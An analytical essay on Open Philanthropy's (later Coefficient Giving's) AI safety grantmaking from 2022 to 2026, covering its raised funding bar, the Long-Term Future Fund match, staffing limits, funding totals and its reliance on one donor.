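In August 2023 both sides announced they were separating. Bergal would step down as chair, and Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with a temporary matching offer. For six months it would add $2 to every $1 that other donors gave the fund, up to $3.5 million. To get the full amount, the fund had to raise $1.75 million from others, for a total of $5.25 million.

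The match was meant to make the fund accountable to other donors. Under the old arrangement, an extra $1 from another donor might have led Open Philanthropy to give the fund $1 less and spend it elsewhere. With the match, an extra $1 brought in more money from Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's community-building grants, said the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other longtermist grants, so part of what the fund's applicants gained may have come at the expense of other applicants.

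Michael St Jules, a commenter, suspected that the fund no longer met Open Philanthropy's new bar and that the match was a polite way to stop funding it, like a large final grant. Parikh thought the offer was some evidence that Open Philanthropy considered the fund a good use of money. The amounts don't suggest that Open Philanthropy was cutting its support. Zhang and Parikh put all donations to the fund in 2022 at $7.4 million, so Open Philanthropy gave between $3.0 million and $3.3 million that year. With the match, it offered slightly more than that over six months, on condition that other people gave too.

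That condition made the summer of 2023 difficult. The fund wanted $6.2 million for the next six months. At the recent rate of giving, it expected about a third of that: $700,000 from donors, or $2.1 million with the match. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, had looked through a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, but the fund was on course to support far fewer. Habryka said that many of the blocked applications came from people who had just finished the MATS training programme, and that they were better than usual. Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for MATS, so it had helped train some of the people who now could not get funding for their work.

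Parikh guessed that $100 in August would be as useful to the fund as $140 three months later, which would mean the projects it was turning away were about 40% better than those it would soon be able to accept. Tyler Maule, a commenter, found this implausible because a fund that expected large donations by December could borrow against them, or pay researchers half their stipend now and the rest later. Zhang replied that the fund could borrow only against firm promises, and it didn't yet have many.

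The appeal worked fairly well. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, enough to spend $550,000 a month against a target of $1 million. By 21 December it had used up the whole match, so it had received at least $5.25 million, about 85% of its fundraising target. Even so, its grants fell from $10 million or $12 million in 2022 (its managers have given both figures) to about $6.7 million in 2023 and $5.4 million in 2024.

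The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund for community building that has also paid for computing power for AI safety researchers, relied even more on Open Philanthropy, which provided 84% of its money in 2022. To decide how much to spend in 2023, the fund's managers estimated how much of its past spending would clear Open Philanthropy's bar for community building. They arrived at $800,000 a month, about three quarters of the fund's average monthly payout in 2022. Open Philanthropy's bar could therefore count against projects that had never applied to it for money.

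The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead increased its AI safety grants from about $7 million in 2022 to about $30 million in 2023, before they fell to about $13 million in 2024. The 2023 total includes Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that Jaan Tallinn also financed. The extra $23 million is close to what the Future Fund had been giving to AI safety every few months, so it replaced a substantial part of the loss for a year. But the money tended to go to organisations in medium or large grants, and would have done less for the students and independent researchers who had relied on the Future Fund's regrantors.

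### Why 28% and 45% don't make a rejection rate

Some 28% of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants would have failed the fund's new bar, and 45% of Open Philanthropy's past grant dollars would have failed Open Philanthropy's new bar. These figures can't be combined, even roughly. The fund's 45% reliance on Open Philanthropy is a separate figure that happens to match.

Suppose the same 100 projects applied to both funders and both percentages held. Open Philanthropy would reject 45 and the Long-Term Future Fund 28. If the two funders agreed completely about which projects were weakest, all 28 would be among the 45, and 28 projects would get no money. If their judgements were unrelated, about 13 would get none. If they never rejected the same project, every project would get money from at least one of them.

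Open Philanthropy and the fund probably made quite similar judgements. They shared staff, and Kagan recalled that the fund's managers tended to rely on Open Philanthropy's view of a person or organisation. An applicant whom one funder had turned down was therefore less likely to succeed with the other than the separate percentages suggest. Zhang and Parikh hoped that separating the two would make the fund a little less likely to repeat Open Philanthropy's mistakes.

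The main problem with the example is that the percentages measure different things. The 28% is a share of grants, most of them small, while the 45% is a share of dollars. The fund looked back over part of one year and Open Philanthropy over 18 months. Neither percentage includes people who already fell below the old bars.

### One person for all technical research

Staff shortages would have held back Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023 even if the bar had stayed the same. By around 2020 it had three people working on technical AI safety grants, with part-time help from Bergal. All three left in 2021, including their leader, Nick Beckstead, who went on to run the Future Fund before it failed. For a while nobody was in charge. Karnofsky handled large grants, such as those to Redwood Research, and Bergal handled smaller ones before she moved to community building full-time.

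Cotra began making grants in October or November 2022, just as FTX failed. She spent her first few months working full-time on applicants who had lost Future Fund money, most of them academics running research groups. She moved to a more normal programme in late January 2023. In September she was still the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on funding technical research, with one colleague due to join in October. The governance and community-building teams were also understaffed, though less severely.

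She spent much of her time renewing existing grants and looking at projects that advisers had recommended. She had chosen not to invite open applications because she could not have kept up with them. Zabel's team ran open calls, mainly for people who wanted to study or change careers. A student who needed money to learn about AI safety could therefore apply, but a researcher with a plan for a new lab, no existing grant and no introduction had no obvious way to do so. Open Philanthropy published a broad call for technical AI safety research in 2025.

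Cotra said that Open Philanthropy also had a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's studies or career change, because new organisations with young founders had often led to complications. She was unsure how to think about such grants, and nobody senior had had time to work out a policy. Each grant therefore needed a long investigation, which made her more reluctant to start one. Many founders would have faced this obstacle even if FTX had not collapsed.

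Cotra wrote in October 2023 that technical AI safety grantmaking was far below where it should be, and that it could easily double or more with more staff. If she was right, Open Philanthropy had money for good technical projects that autumn but too few people to find and check them, so hiring would have helped applicants more than lowering the bar.

Losing staff had much the same effect as raising the bar, at least for projects near the line, so the two were hard to separate even in principle. Under Karnofsky's guidance, investigators could fund tier 5 grants only if they didn't take much time to investigate, and about 30% of the old longtermist spending had been in that tier. A busy team would therefore turn down a slightly complicated tier 5 project that a team with spare time might have funded.

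Staff shortages affected total funding less than one might expect. Cotra noted that technical grants were considerably larger in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, when more people had worked on them. Renewing a $5 million grant to a familiar organisation can take less work than vetting fifty strangers who want $20,000 each, so a staff shortage does the most harm to applicants the funder doesn't know.

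### Did the money for AI safety fall?

Whether Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants shrank after 2022 depends on which grants one counts. Cotra estimated technical grants only. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted the AI programme's published grants by subject, excluding those for policy work. Its main series also leaves out evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. A separate outside count of all the main funders includes Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety.

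| What the count covers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical grants (Cotra's estimate) | about $25 million | a similar sum by October | |
| AI programme without policy or evaluations | $62.1 million | $43.4 million | $10.8 million (projected) |
| AI programme without policy, evaluations included | | | $28 million (part of the year) |
| All AI safety | | $46 million | $63.6 million |

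The second row falls by 83% in two years, while the last row rises by 38% in one year, so a reader who saw only one of them would get a very different impression of what happened.

Cotra's figure for 2022 is less than half the outside count, probably because the two include different grants. The outside count includes everything in the AI programme except policy and evaluations, so it covers money for training people and building the field, much of which Cotra may have left out. The November 2022 grants to MATS and the Center for AI Safety alone came to about $8.7 million, nearly a quarter of the difference. The outside analyst also spent only a few hours on the work, classified most grants by their names and warned of errors.

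The two outside counts for 2023 are also inconsistent. If both were right and complete, Open Philanthropy would have spent only about $2.6 million on AI policy and evaluations combined, although it had a team for AI governance. The counts must have classified or dated some grants differently. Neither search of the AI programme would include the community-building grants that brought people into AI safety, so a project that moved from the AI programme to the community-building one would look like a cut.

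Most of the apparent collapse in 2024 reflects a shift in funding toward evaluations. They made up 68% of the $28 million, largely because Open Philanthropy had asked for proposals on benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. That leaves about $9 million for everything else. The full-year projection of $10.8 million for these other grants assumes that the data covered about ten months. Scaling up the $28 million in the same way gives about $34 million for the year. This is still 45% below the total for 2022, which didn't include evaluations, so the shift doesn't explain the whole fall. However, Open Philanthropy often publishes grants late, which makes the most recent year in any such count look too low.

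The shift in which subjects were funded mattered to applicants as much as the total amount of funding. Someone who built tests for dangerous abilities in language models was better placed in 2024 than in 2022, while someone who studied the theory of alignment or the inner workings of models had much less money to compete for. The outside analyst worried that this would leave people with an excellent understanding of when AI systems became dangerous but no way of making them safe. Open calls also mattered a lot, because when Open Philanthropy had people ready to handle proposals on one subject, much of the money went there.

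The higher bar doesn't explain the timing of the decline very well. Investigators began using the new guidance around the start of 2023. Grants outside policy and evaluations fell by 30% that year and then by 75% in 2024. Two-year grants could explain some of the delay, because Open Philanthropy would not have had to decide whether to renew them until 2024. But a change in what it wanted to fund is a simpler explanation for such a large drop in the second year.

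Even if total funding had held steady, the higher bar could still have hurt some applicants, because money could have moved from weaker projects to better ones. Those who lost out had few other funders to turn to. In 2024, Open Philanthropy supplied about 57% of the $111 million in AI safety funding that the broader count found across all funders.

### Two organisations that lost money

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had the clearest documented cut. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million for it over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. Open Philanthropy seems to have applied its ranking method here, since Karnofsky's team had sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately. But the grant record doesn't include a reason, so the cut may be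 unrelated to the higher bar.

Lightcone's closure of its Berkeley office shows why it is risky to infer the bar's effects from timing alone. Lightcone had run the shared office since August 2021 for people working on AI safety and related causes, at a cost of about $110,000 a month for rent, food and contractors. It closed the office in March 2023, less than two months after Karnofsky announced the new bar. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka explained that he had lost faith in the community the office served, a change that FTX's collapse had sped up, and no longer wanted to help it grow. His colleague Ben added that the office took too much of the team's attention. One of the staff later indicated that Open Philanthropy had thought the office worth the money and would have kept paying for it.

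AI Safety Camp's case is closer to a plain refusal. The camp is a part-time, mostly online programme in which newcomers spend a few months on a research project in a small team. Some of its earlier grants had come from FTX money, and after the collapse its organisers set aside $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded it back. That would have funded more than four low-cost editions of the camp at $58,000 each. In early 2023 the organisers asked Open Philanthropy to cover the sum, and it refused. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, knew of at least one other group that had the same experience. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024) reports that by January 2024 the organisers were running an edition with 130 participants and had no money for their own salaries.

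Ellen thought the camp was a poor fit for Open Philanthropy's programmes because it didn't select hard for exceptional young people, and that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies hadn't helped. He did not blame the higher bar. Open Philanthropy's own reasons aren't public.

The Long-Term Future Fund had also turned the camp down, but its grantmaker, Habryka, explained why. He had looked at the project leaders and was unexcited by almost all of them. He felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps, but thought these leaders were markedly weaker than those of past years. Thomas Kwa, the alignment researcher whom the Future Fund had once supported, suspected that funders had good reasons. He pointed out that MATS now attracted the strongest applicants and that the recent camps had produced few papers. A former participant who had given the camp €5,000 disagreed.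 He said that he might never have entered the field without the camp, and that several of his colleagues at the safety group Apollo Research had also attended. He gave little weight to the funders' refusals because he wasn't that impressed by their judgement.

Habryka's explanation is about quality, but it doesn't rule out the bar. He had considered funding the few teams he liked and decided against it because there were so few. A year earlier, with more money about, he might have made the same assessment and written a small cheque anyway. Grantmakers almost always explain a refusal by describing the project, and a project that is good enough at one bar isn't good enough at the next. (The camp did survive, and ran a cut-down tenth edition.)

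### What would isolate the bar's effect?

To measure the effect of the bar alone, Open Philanthropy would need its records of rejected applications, with the date and amount of each, the team that handled it and the reason the team gave at the time. Comparing the number of approvals before and after January 2023 wouldn't be enough, because the applicants also changed as former FTX grantees joined the pool and more people became interested in AI.

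A better test would be to give grant investigators a sample of the applications they refused in 2023 and ask which they would have approved under the guidance of early 2022. The share they picked would be a fair estimate of the share of refusals the higher bar caused. The Long-Term Future Fund did something similar when it applied its new bar to old grants, which was easy because it had kept numerical ratings. Open Philanthropy would have to rely on its investigators' memory of the old standard, which gets less reliable every year. The test would also miss people who read about the higher bar and never applied. Karnofsky worried about them when he announced the bar, and encouraged people to apply if in doubt because strong applicants sometimes underestimated their chances.

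Outsiders could use public data to get a rough picture of what happened to AI safety applicants. The Future Fund had published the names of many of its AI grantees before it failed, and Open Philanthropy publishes most of its own grants. Someone could check how many of those grantees later received money from Open Philanthropy, how much they received and how long they waited. Those with no later grant on record would include people who were refused, people who never applied and people who had found a job, so the next step would be to ask them.

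## Was the higher bar kept after 2023?

Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar for grants on catastrophic risks after reviewing its priorities in 2023, and it has not announced a lower one since. It is harder to tell whether the standard has stayed the same in practice, because Open Philanthropy never put a number on the bar for this work. By September 2026 the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, expected that year's commitments to AI safety to be about six times those of 2024.

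### The review of 2023

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff began working out how to advise Moskovitz and Tuna on dividing their money between global catastrophic risks and global health and wellbeing. Berger published the outcome in March 2024. Open Philanthropy would keep the higher bar for catastrophic risks and try to roughly double its spending on them over the next few years. If it couldn't find enough grants above the bar, it would spend less, at least for now.

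The fall in assets and the loss of the Future Fund were both reasons to put extra money into reducing catastrophic risks. The surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT was harder to weigh. AI risk was getting far more attention, but still little money from other philanthropists. Governments were passing laws and setting up safety institutes, so grantees had more chances to influence policy. Berger also expected AI to change the world more than he had previously thought.

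When a funder fixes its bar, the supply of projects above that bar determines how much it spends, so the plan to double spending was closer to a forecast than a fixed budget. To double spending in three years, projects above the bar would have to grow by 26% a year, or by 19% a year to double it in four. They had been growing by about 50% a year, so spending could still have doubled on time after a sharp slowdown, as long as Open Philanthropy had enough staff to find the projects.

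If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money to another portfolio, and it had not decided which. Karnofsky's ranking left out global health grants, so Open Philanthropy could not use it to make that choice.

The expansion in 2023 was in staff. Berger wrote that grants for catastrophic risks hadn't increased much yet, but that a hiring round begun in the autumn was about to add between ten and fifteen people. The review also delayed other work. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy put off advertising for someone to run its grants on lead poisoning because nobody knew what the budget would be. Lead work got its own budget six months later, which suggests that staff had largely settled how to divide the money by about September.

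### Good Ventures narrows its scope

In June 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default. Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to support fewer strategies, ones they believed in more strongly and had time to engage with. For example, Good Ventures would not fund work on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore. It also considered itself the wrong funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy.

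This was a change in scope, meaning the subjects a funder will consider at all, but it can look like a higher bar to rejected applicants. Suppose the bar is 5 and Good Ventures stops funding research on digital minds. A digital minds project worth 9 gets nothing, while a project worth 6 that tests language models still gets funded. The money the first project would have received can now go to one that was just below the bar, perhaps worth 4.9, so the bar for everyone else falls slightly. The rejected researchers might still conclude that the bar had risen above 9.

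When a funder raises its bar, it drops only the projects that fall between the old bar and the new one, but when it leaves a subject, it drops everything there, including the best work. Other donors looking for excellent projects without funding would therefore do better to start with the abandoned subjects.

Open Philanthropy blurred the distinction by announcing a higher bar for grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth". Moskovitz had in mind burdens other than money, such as the effort of defending a grant in public. If a grant does 8 units of good per dollar but causes its funder trouble equivalent to 3 units per dollar, its net value is 5, so a funder with a bar of 6 should turn it down, while a donor with the same bar who wouldn't have that trouble should accept it. Applicants could not see how much their subject counted against them.

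The 5% figure can also understate the effect of the cuts on a single field. Open Philanthropy was giving more than $750 million a year by then, and 5% of that is about $38 million. A small field with one large funder could lose most of its money in a cut of that size.

Good Ventures reversed part of the decision in 2025. On 1 October, Open Philanthropy reported that it would consider work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run future. It would judge proposals in the last two categories case by case for the time being. Its staff didn't think this changed much in practice, because they were increasingly taking proposals to other donors anyway. The update didn't address how cost-effective a grant had to be.

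### Why technical research got so little in 2024

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called this rate too slow and said the organisation was now trying to catch up. He attributed the slow pace mainly to difficulty hiring senior people, including a failed search for an outside expert to run the programme, and to disappointing past technical grants.

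A funder disappointed by a field's results will reject more proposals from it even if the bar stays the same. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more useful. Researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems, whereas before they mostly had to reason about hypothetical ones.

Favaloro, who had co-written the July 2022 post on GiveWell with Berger, took over technical grants from Ajeya Cotra in late 2024. Cotra had thought technical grantmaking could easily double with more staff. Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back, but when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

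The next year's results supported Cotra, though the models had also improved by then. Favaloro's new team opened a call for proposals in early 2025 that aimed to give out at least $40 million. More than 200 technical grants that year totaled $157 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A search for finished plans was likely to miss people who had never written one because nobody was inviting applications.

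### Six times the money in two years

Coefficient Giving has published its own totals for the years since 2024:

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million | |
| Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion (expected) |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

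The figure in the second row is much higher than the outside count of $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2024. Coefficient Giving's figure includes money for training people and building the field, and the outside count probably missed grants that Open Philanthropy published late or not at all.

By these figures, spending on AI safety and biosecurity together rose from $198 million in 2024 to $416 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy had expected such a doubling to take a few years. The growth in 2026 surprised Berger, its chief executive, who had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because helping to start new organisations takes more staff time per dollar than expanding existing ones. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than it gave to AI safety in all of 2025. This was about 50% more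 than the $235 million of longtermist grants that Haydn Belfield had counted for the 18 months behind the 55% figure.

### Could the bar have stayed the same?

If good projects had kept growing by 50% a year, spending at a fixed bar would have grown by a factor of 2.25 between 2024 and 2026. AI safety commitments are rising about sixfold over the same period, so something else must account for the remaining factor of more than 2.5.

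This is partly because many of the new commitments cover several years. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is to receive $68 million over three. But Epoch's grant is more than double what it received over the previous four years, so its yearly funding is now at least two and a half times what it was.

Coefficient Giving also approves grants faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to draw other mathematicians into AI safety, it approved $10 million for an institute he leads. Some of the 2026 money may therefore be going to projects that would have cleared the bar in 2024 if staff had had time to review them. The head of AI and biosecurity grants had also come to expect transformative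 AI sooner, which raises the value of projects that can start now.

All of this could have happened with the same bar, but the size of the new grants is a reason to doubt that it did. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more money, partly to pay for computing power and higher salaries, and most of its catastrophic risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Karnofsky's team had sometimes ranked the first part of a grant well above the rest. By that logic, a funder that triples a grantee's budget is paying for work further down the grantee's list of priorities. The extra work can still meet the old bar if everything on the list has become more valuable, as Coefficient Giving believes, but outsiders can't check whether it has.

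Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down many proposals, "even good ones", and considers staff time its main constraint. When time is scarcer than money, a project can be well above the bar and still not be funded. Suppose money not spent on a grant would do 5 units of good per dollar elsewhere. A $20 million grant that does 6 units per dollar and takes 100 hours to investigate gains 20 million units over the alternative, or 200,000 per hour of work. A $200,000 grant that does 10 units per dollar and takes 40 hours gains only 25,000 per hour. A grantmaker short of time should choose the large grant, even though the small one does more good per dollar. A student or a two-person research group could therefore find money as hard to get in 2026 as in 2023, despite the much larger total.

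The bar could also change gradually because of how grants are compared. When Coefficient Giving announced its new name in November 2025, it explained that formal cost-effectiveness estimates are less informative about individual grants when the goal is hard to measure, such as reducing the risk of bioterrorism. For such work, its staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking proposals against one another. Investigators used a similar method in January 2023, with past grants as the reference. If they compare each new proposal with recent grants, and the weakest of those get slightly worse every year, the bar will fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

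### The global health bar did come down

Coefficient Giving publishes a numerical bar for global health, which it lowered from roughly 2,100x to 2,000x in December 2025, according to *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Good Ventures' assets had risen by about 50% since the end of 2023, but staff had found better projects in newer programmes, which kept the bar from falling further.

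Seven months later, Coefficient Giving halved it to about 1,000x, its level in 2022 and early 2023. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes this mainly to an expected rise in future philanthropic money, from Good Ventures and others. If other donors will soon pay for many of the best projects, a dollar saved for later will do less good than one spent today. The commenter Jakob had proposed the same rule in November 2022.

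Lowering the bar because more money is expected also reverses the FTX argument, which raised the bar because money had been lost. Much of the money Coefficient Giving now expects would come from people made rich by shares in AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the money may not arrive. This time it is at least paying for grants with money Good Ventures already has, so the main danger is that grantees expand and then find nobody else to fund their larger budgets.

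Anthropic's staff are likely to care about AI safety at least as much as global health, so the same reasoning seems to support a lower bar for AI grants. Coefficient Giving hasn't said whether it accepts that conclusion. The change in global health doesn't show that the bar for AI grants also changed, because the organisation doesn't try to measure all its causes on one scale. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes dividing money among several sets of moral and practical assumptions according to how credible each set seems. A funder that works this way can halve its bar for malaria nets without changing its bar for AI research.

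### Has the promised second review appeared?

Berger wrote in March 2024 that Open Philanthropy expected to revisit the division between its two portfolios "before the end of 2026". As of 5 December 2026, with a few weeks left, Coefficient Giving had published nothing it presented as that review.

Open Philanthropy had made very large decisions about both GiveWell's recommendations and AI. On 30 November, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced funding that brought the total for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. That is an average of $1.5 billion a year, compared with the $100 million a year that Open Philanthropy settled on in 2023. Reid justified the increase by the expected growth in future funding, much as in July, and did not present it as the result of a new comparison with AI.

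In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Dalva objected to the earlier $1 billion commitment because he expected money for AI, biosecurity and several other causes to do more good over ten years. Another reader replied that the commitment might hardly reduce spending on those causes, because Moskovitz's portfolio had grown and money from Anthropic was expected. Dalva said he would be much less opposed if that were true. Another commenter quoted Moskovitz as saying that budgets were surging "across all categories". Nobody answered a question about how Coefficient Giving splits its money between worldviews, and the organisation says it has no precise formula.

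The rise in every budget may have made a formal review seem less urgent. Berger wrote in March 2026 that with nearly every fund growing, Coefficient Giving needed to think less about marginal trade-offs and more about ambitious projects. He added that it still faced some budget decisions in which one cause could gain only at another's expense. A funder whose budgets are all growing still has to decide how fast each should grow, and Dalva's objection applies to that decision too.

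### How much still depends on one fortune?

When Good Ventures narrowed its scope in 2024, Open Philanthropy admitted that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. Other donors' share of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed has since grown modestly, from about 15% in 2024 (a little over $100 million) to roughly 20% in 2025 (more than $200 million of just over $1 billion).

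These figures imply that Good Ventures' contribution grew from about $570 million to about $800 million, an increase more than twice that of all the other donors combined. Coefficient Giving had come to rely on Moskovitz and Tuna for a smaller share of its giving, but it would have had to replace more money if they had stopped.

AI safety probably gained less from the new donors than the overall figures suggest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in November 2025 that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health causes. Open Philanthropy's first fund with other donors was for lead poisoning and accounted for $125 million in commitments. But Open Philanthropy's staff also helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors to catastrophic risk work in about a year, including to some organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

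Coefficient Giving hasn't published other donors' share of its giving for 2026. Smith reported in September that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion, so other donors would have to give about $400 million, twice as much as in 2025, to keep their share at 20%. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) attributes the increase in global health giving to a one-off surge from Good Ventures, which would tend to lower other donors' share.

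New donors also reduce the risk less if their fortunes rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI, as the staff of AI companies certainly are. Suppose two donors each have a 10% chance of losing most of their money. The chance that both do is 1% if the risks are independent, but 10% if the losses would come from the same crash. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might be tolerable, because money for AI safety would be worth much less after a crash. That could be true if the crash meant that dangerous AI was a long way off. But if investors had paid too much for companies whose models kept improving, researchers would need the money as much as before.
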